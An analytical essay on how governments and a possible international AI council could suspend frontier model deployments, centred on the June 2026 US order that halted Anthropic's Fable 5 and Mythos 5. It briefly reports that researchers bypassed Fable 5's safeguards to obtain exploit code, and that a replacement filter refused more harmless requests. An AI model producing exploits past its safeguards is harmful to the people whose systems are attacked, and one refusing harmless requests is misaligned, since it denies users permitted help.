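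These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use formal powers where these are not enough. By early December, it did not appear to have announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. Four months is a short record, and because the dialogues are private, outsiders cannot tell whether companies complied or the Commission held back.

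### The American directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

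The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might deploy the models. He required a licence for any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The department used a type of letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. According to Lawfare, this avoids the public consultation that a new rule would need.

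Anthropic understood the government's concern differently. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. The company argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

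Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. According to S&P Global, Commerce Department official Kessler later told members of Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

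The models were unavailable to the general public for 19 days. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

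The order may have made the government's threat more credible to other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI said it had limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its newest products, but it might have agreed anyway. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the government's influence over OpenAI to voluntary testing agreements.

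The Commerce Department's legal authority was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who send questions to a model never receive the model itself, so access may not count as an export. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. A company that challenged the order in court on 23 June also argued that access is not an export.

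Anthropic had no hearing before the June order took effect, and nobody outside the American government had to approve it. Earlier that year, the government had put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This does not prove that the order was a reprisal, but when one authority can act without a hearing, it is hard for anyone to rule that out.

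One government can therefore stop a deployment within hours if the company is on its territory. The episode is not evidence that an international body could do the same. Lutnick needed no other country's vote, and he could rely on American prosecutors. The developer's home state was also the one accusing it. An international body would most need its own power when the home state was defending the developer.

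### How a developer differs from an accused government

Article 7 takes the vote away from "the Member State in question". In a case against a company, no member state is formally accused, so a treaty that copied this wording might leave the developer's home state free to vote. The treaty would have to exclude the home state expressly and define "home state". A developer might have its headquarters in one country, train its models in a second and run them in a third. If the treaty excluded only the headquarters country, a government that wanted to keep the company's data centres could still vote to protect it.

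A company may nevertheless be easier to deter than a government, because a suspended developer loses sales from the first day. If a model has six months before a better one replaces it, a 19-day suspension takes up about a tenth of that time. A company also cannot retaliate by vetoing a budget or a foreign policy decision, though its home state can do so for it.

Few states host frontier developers. Finke assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest state. Most members of an AI council would have no frontier developer to protect, so they would be less deterred by the fear of being next, which held back some EU governments. But they would still depend on the host countries for models and chips, and could lose access if they voted against those countries' wishes.

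Governments without an AI industry would also lose little from a mistaken suspension, which might make them too ready to vote for one. A country with rival developers has an even stronger motive to do so. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a seven-month halt in the United States would let them catch up, so China might support it whether or not the American model was dangerous. The two countries are less likely than Poland and Hungary were to promise to protect each other, but each might oppose a penalty against the other to avoid setting a precedent.

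AI also changes much faster than Article 7 cases proceed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The Polish case remained open for almost six and a half years. At the slowest of these rates, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the case began would have needed less than 10²² when it ended. At the fastest rate, the same fall would take less than two years. Nobody knows whether either rate would last that long, but if an AI body's hearing took years, many more developers could by then afford to train an equally capable model.

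A decision about a single named model would also soon be out of date. Lutnick's order named two models, but he lifted it in return for commitments that covered future ones too. An international body's decisions would need to cover a developer's later models, or any model above a certain level of ability. The body could also impose a temporary halt first and hear the developer afterwards. The halt would have an expiry date, like emergency changes in the treaty drafts.

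An open-weight model also cannot be recalled once people have copied its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because people used it through computers that the company or its partners controlled. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but he says a single cluster of a few chips can run it. He classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

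If the Commission recalled an open-weight model under Article 93, it could have the official copies removed from the EU market but could not reach every copy people had already downloaded. Suspending a state's voting rights does not have this problem. Punishing the developer might deter others but would not remove the danger, so the body would have to act before release. Barnett would go further and prevent the training of dangerous models, because other governments could not verify that a developer had deleted every copy. He works at MIRI, which favours international limits on training, but weights are easy to copy whether or not one shares that view.

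A release may be irreversible, but a pause can be lifted, so governments could reasonably require less certainty for a pause than for a finding that the developer broke the rules. If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe one, a pause is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 1 per cent. That ratio is illustrative, and nobody can measure it reliably. A government that put the chance of danger at 5 per cent might support a short pause but refuse to find that the developer had broken the rules. A body that required such a finding before any pause would not get that government's vote for a pause.

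### A vote in a council of fifteen

Suppose 15 governments must decide whether to suspend a developer's deployment rights. The developer's home state and one ally are certain to vote against. The table shows what happens if the other 13 all vote in favour, and the chance of suspension if each independently has a 90 or a 70 per cent chance of doing so.

| Rule | Votes in favour needed | Result if all 13 agree | Chance if each is 90% likely to agree | Chance if each is 70% likely to agree |
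|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of all 15 | 15 | Fails, because the home state and its ally object | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity without the home state | 14 | Fails, because the ally objects | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds of the other 14 | 10 | Passes by 13 votes to 1 | 97% | 42% |

Under unanimity, a committed ally of the home state can block a suspension even if the home state has no vote. If that ally were as likely to agree as the other 13, at 90 per cent each, the chance of a suspension would rise to 23 per cent under unanimity and 99 per cent under the two-thirds rule. The lower threshold doesn't guarantee a suspension either, because even ten votes are hard to get when governments have serious doubts about the case, as the last column of the table shows.

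Under a two-thirds rule, excluding the home state from the vote makes no difference if it would have voted against the suspension. Ten of the other 14 governments must agree either way, because two thirds of 15 is ten and two thirds of 14 rounds up to ten. The exclusion matters only if the home state wants to suspend its own developer, as the American government did in June 2026. The council then needs ten of the other governments instead of nine.

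Five governments can block a suspension under this rule by voting against it or abstaining, but a single government cannot. A powerful home state might find five willing to do so. If the council gave permanent seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, as one treaty draft proposes, an American developer would avoid suspension if Britain, France and three elected members declined to support it.

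### Whether the home state would carry out the decision

Even after a vote of 13 to 1, somebody would have to make the developer switch off the model. The council would have no police, and the developer would be headquartered in the country that voted against the decision, perhaps with many of its computers there too.

Even a willing government might lack the legal power to carry out a council decision. Perez notes that the US Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI systems, and that President Trump's June 2026 executive order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. An American government would have to rely on other laws, such as the export controls whose use against Anthropic was doubtful, or ask Congress for a new one. Of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding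 requirements to stop systems, and none fully explained how authorities should coordinate a stop or when the system could run again.

An unwilling government is a greater obstacle. Let r be the chance that the home state enforces a decision it opposed. With the other 13 governments each 90 per cent likely to support a suspension, the chance that the model actually goes offline is:

0.97 × r

If r is one in five, that chance is about 19 per cent. If a developer knows its government will never enforce the decision, r is zero and the council's vote adds nothing to the threat. Moving from unanimity to two thirds raises the chance of a decision against a protected developer, but those are the decisions its home state is least likely to carry out.

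A home state that agreed with the council could in principle stop the developer on its own, but it might be unwilling to for fear that a foreign competitor would overtake its developer during the pause. A council decision that stopped both countries' developers could remove that fear if each government could check that the other had complied. The council would then be useful even though it could force neither government to act.

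The other members could also act without the home state. They could bar the model from their markets, as the EU already can, which would cost the developer sales but would not stop it training new models. Some also have influence over the supply of chips. Barnett points out that a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. Governments that host those suppliers could restrict future deliveries, though the developer could keep using the chips it already had. The home state could retaliate against either measure.

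The EU may provide an early test of whether control over access to a large market can replace the home state's cooperation. If the Commission asks an American developer to withdraw a model and the US government objects, the company will have to choose between obeying a foreign authority and relying on its own government's support. The case would be much less informative if the US government supported the request, because the company would face pressure from both sides.
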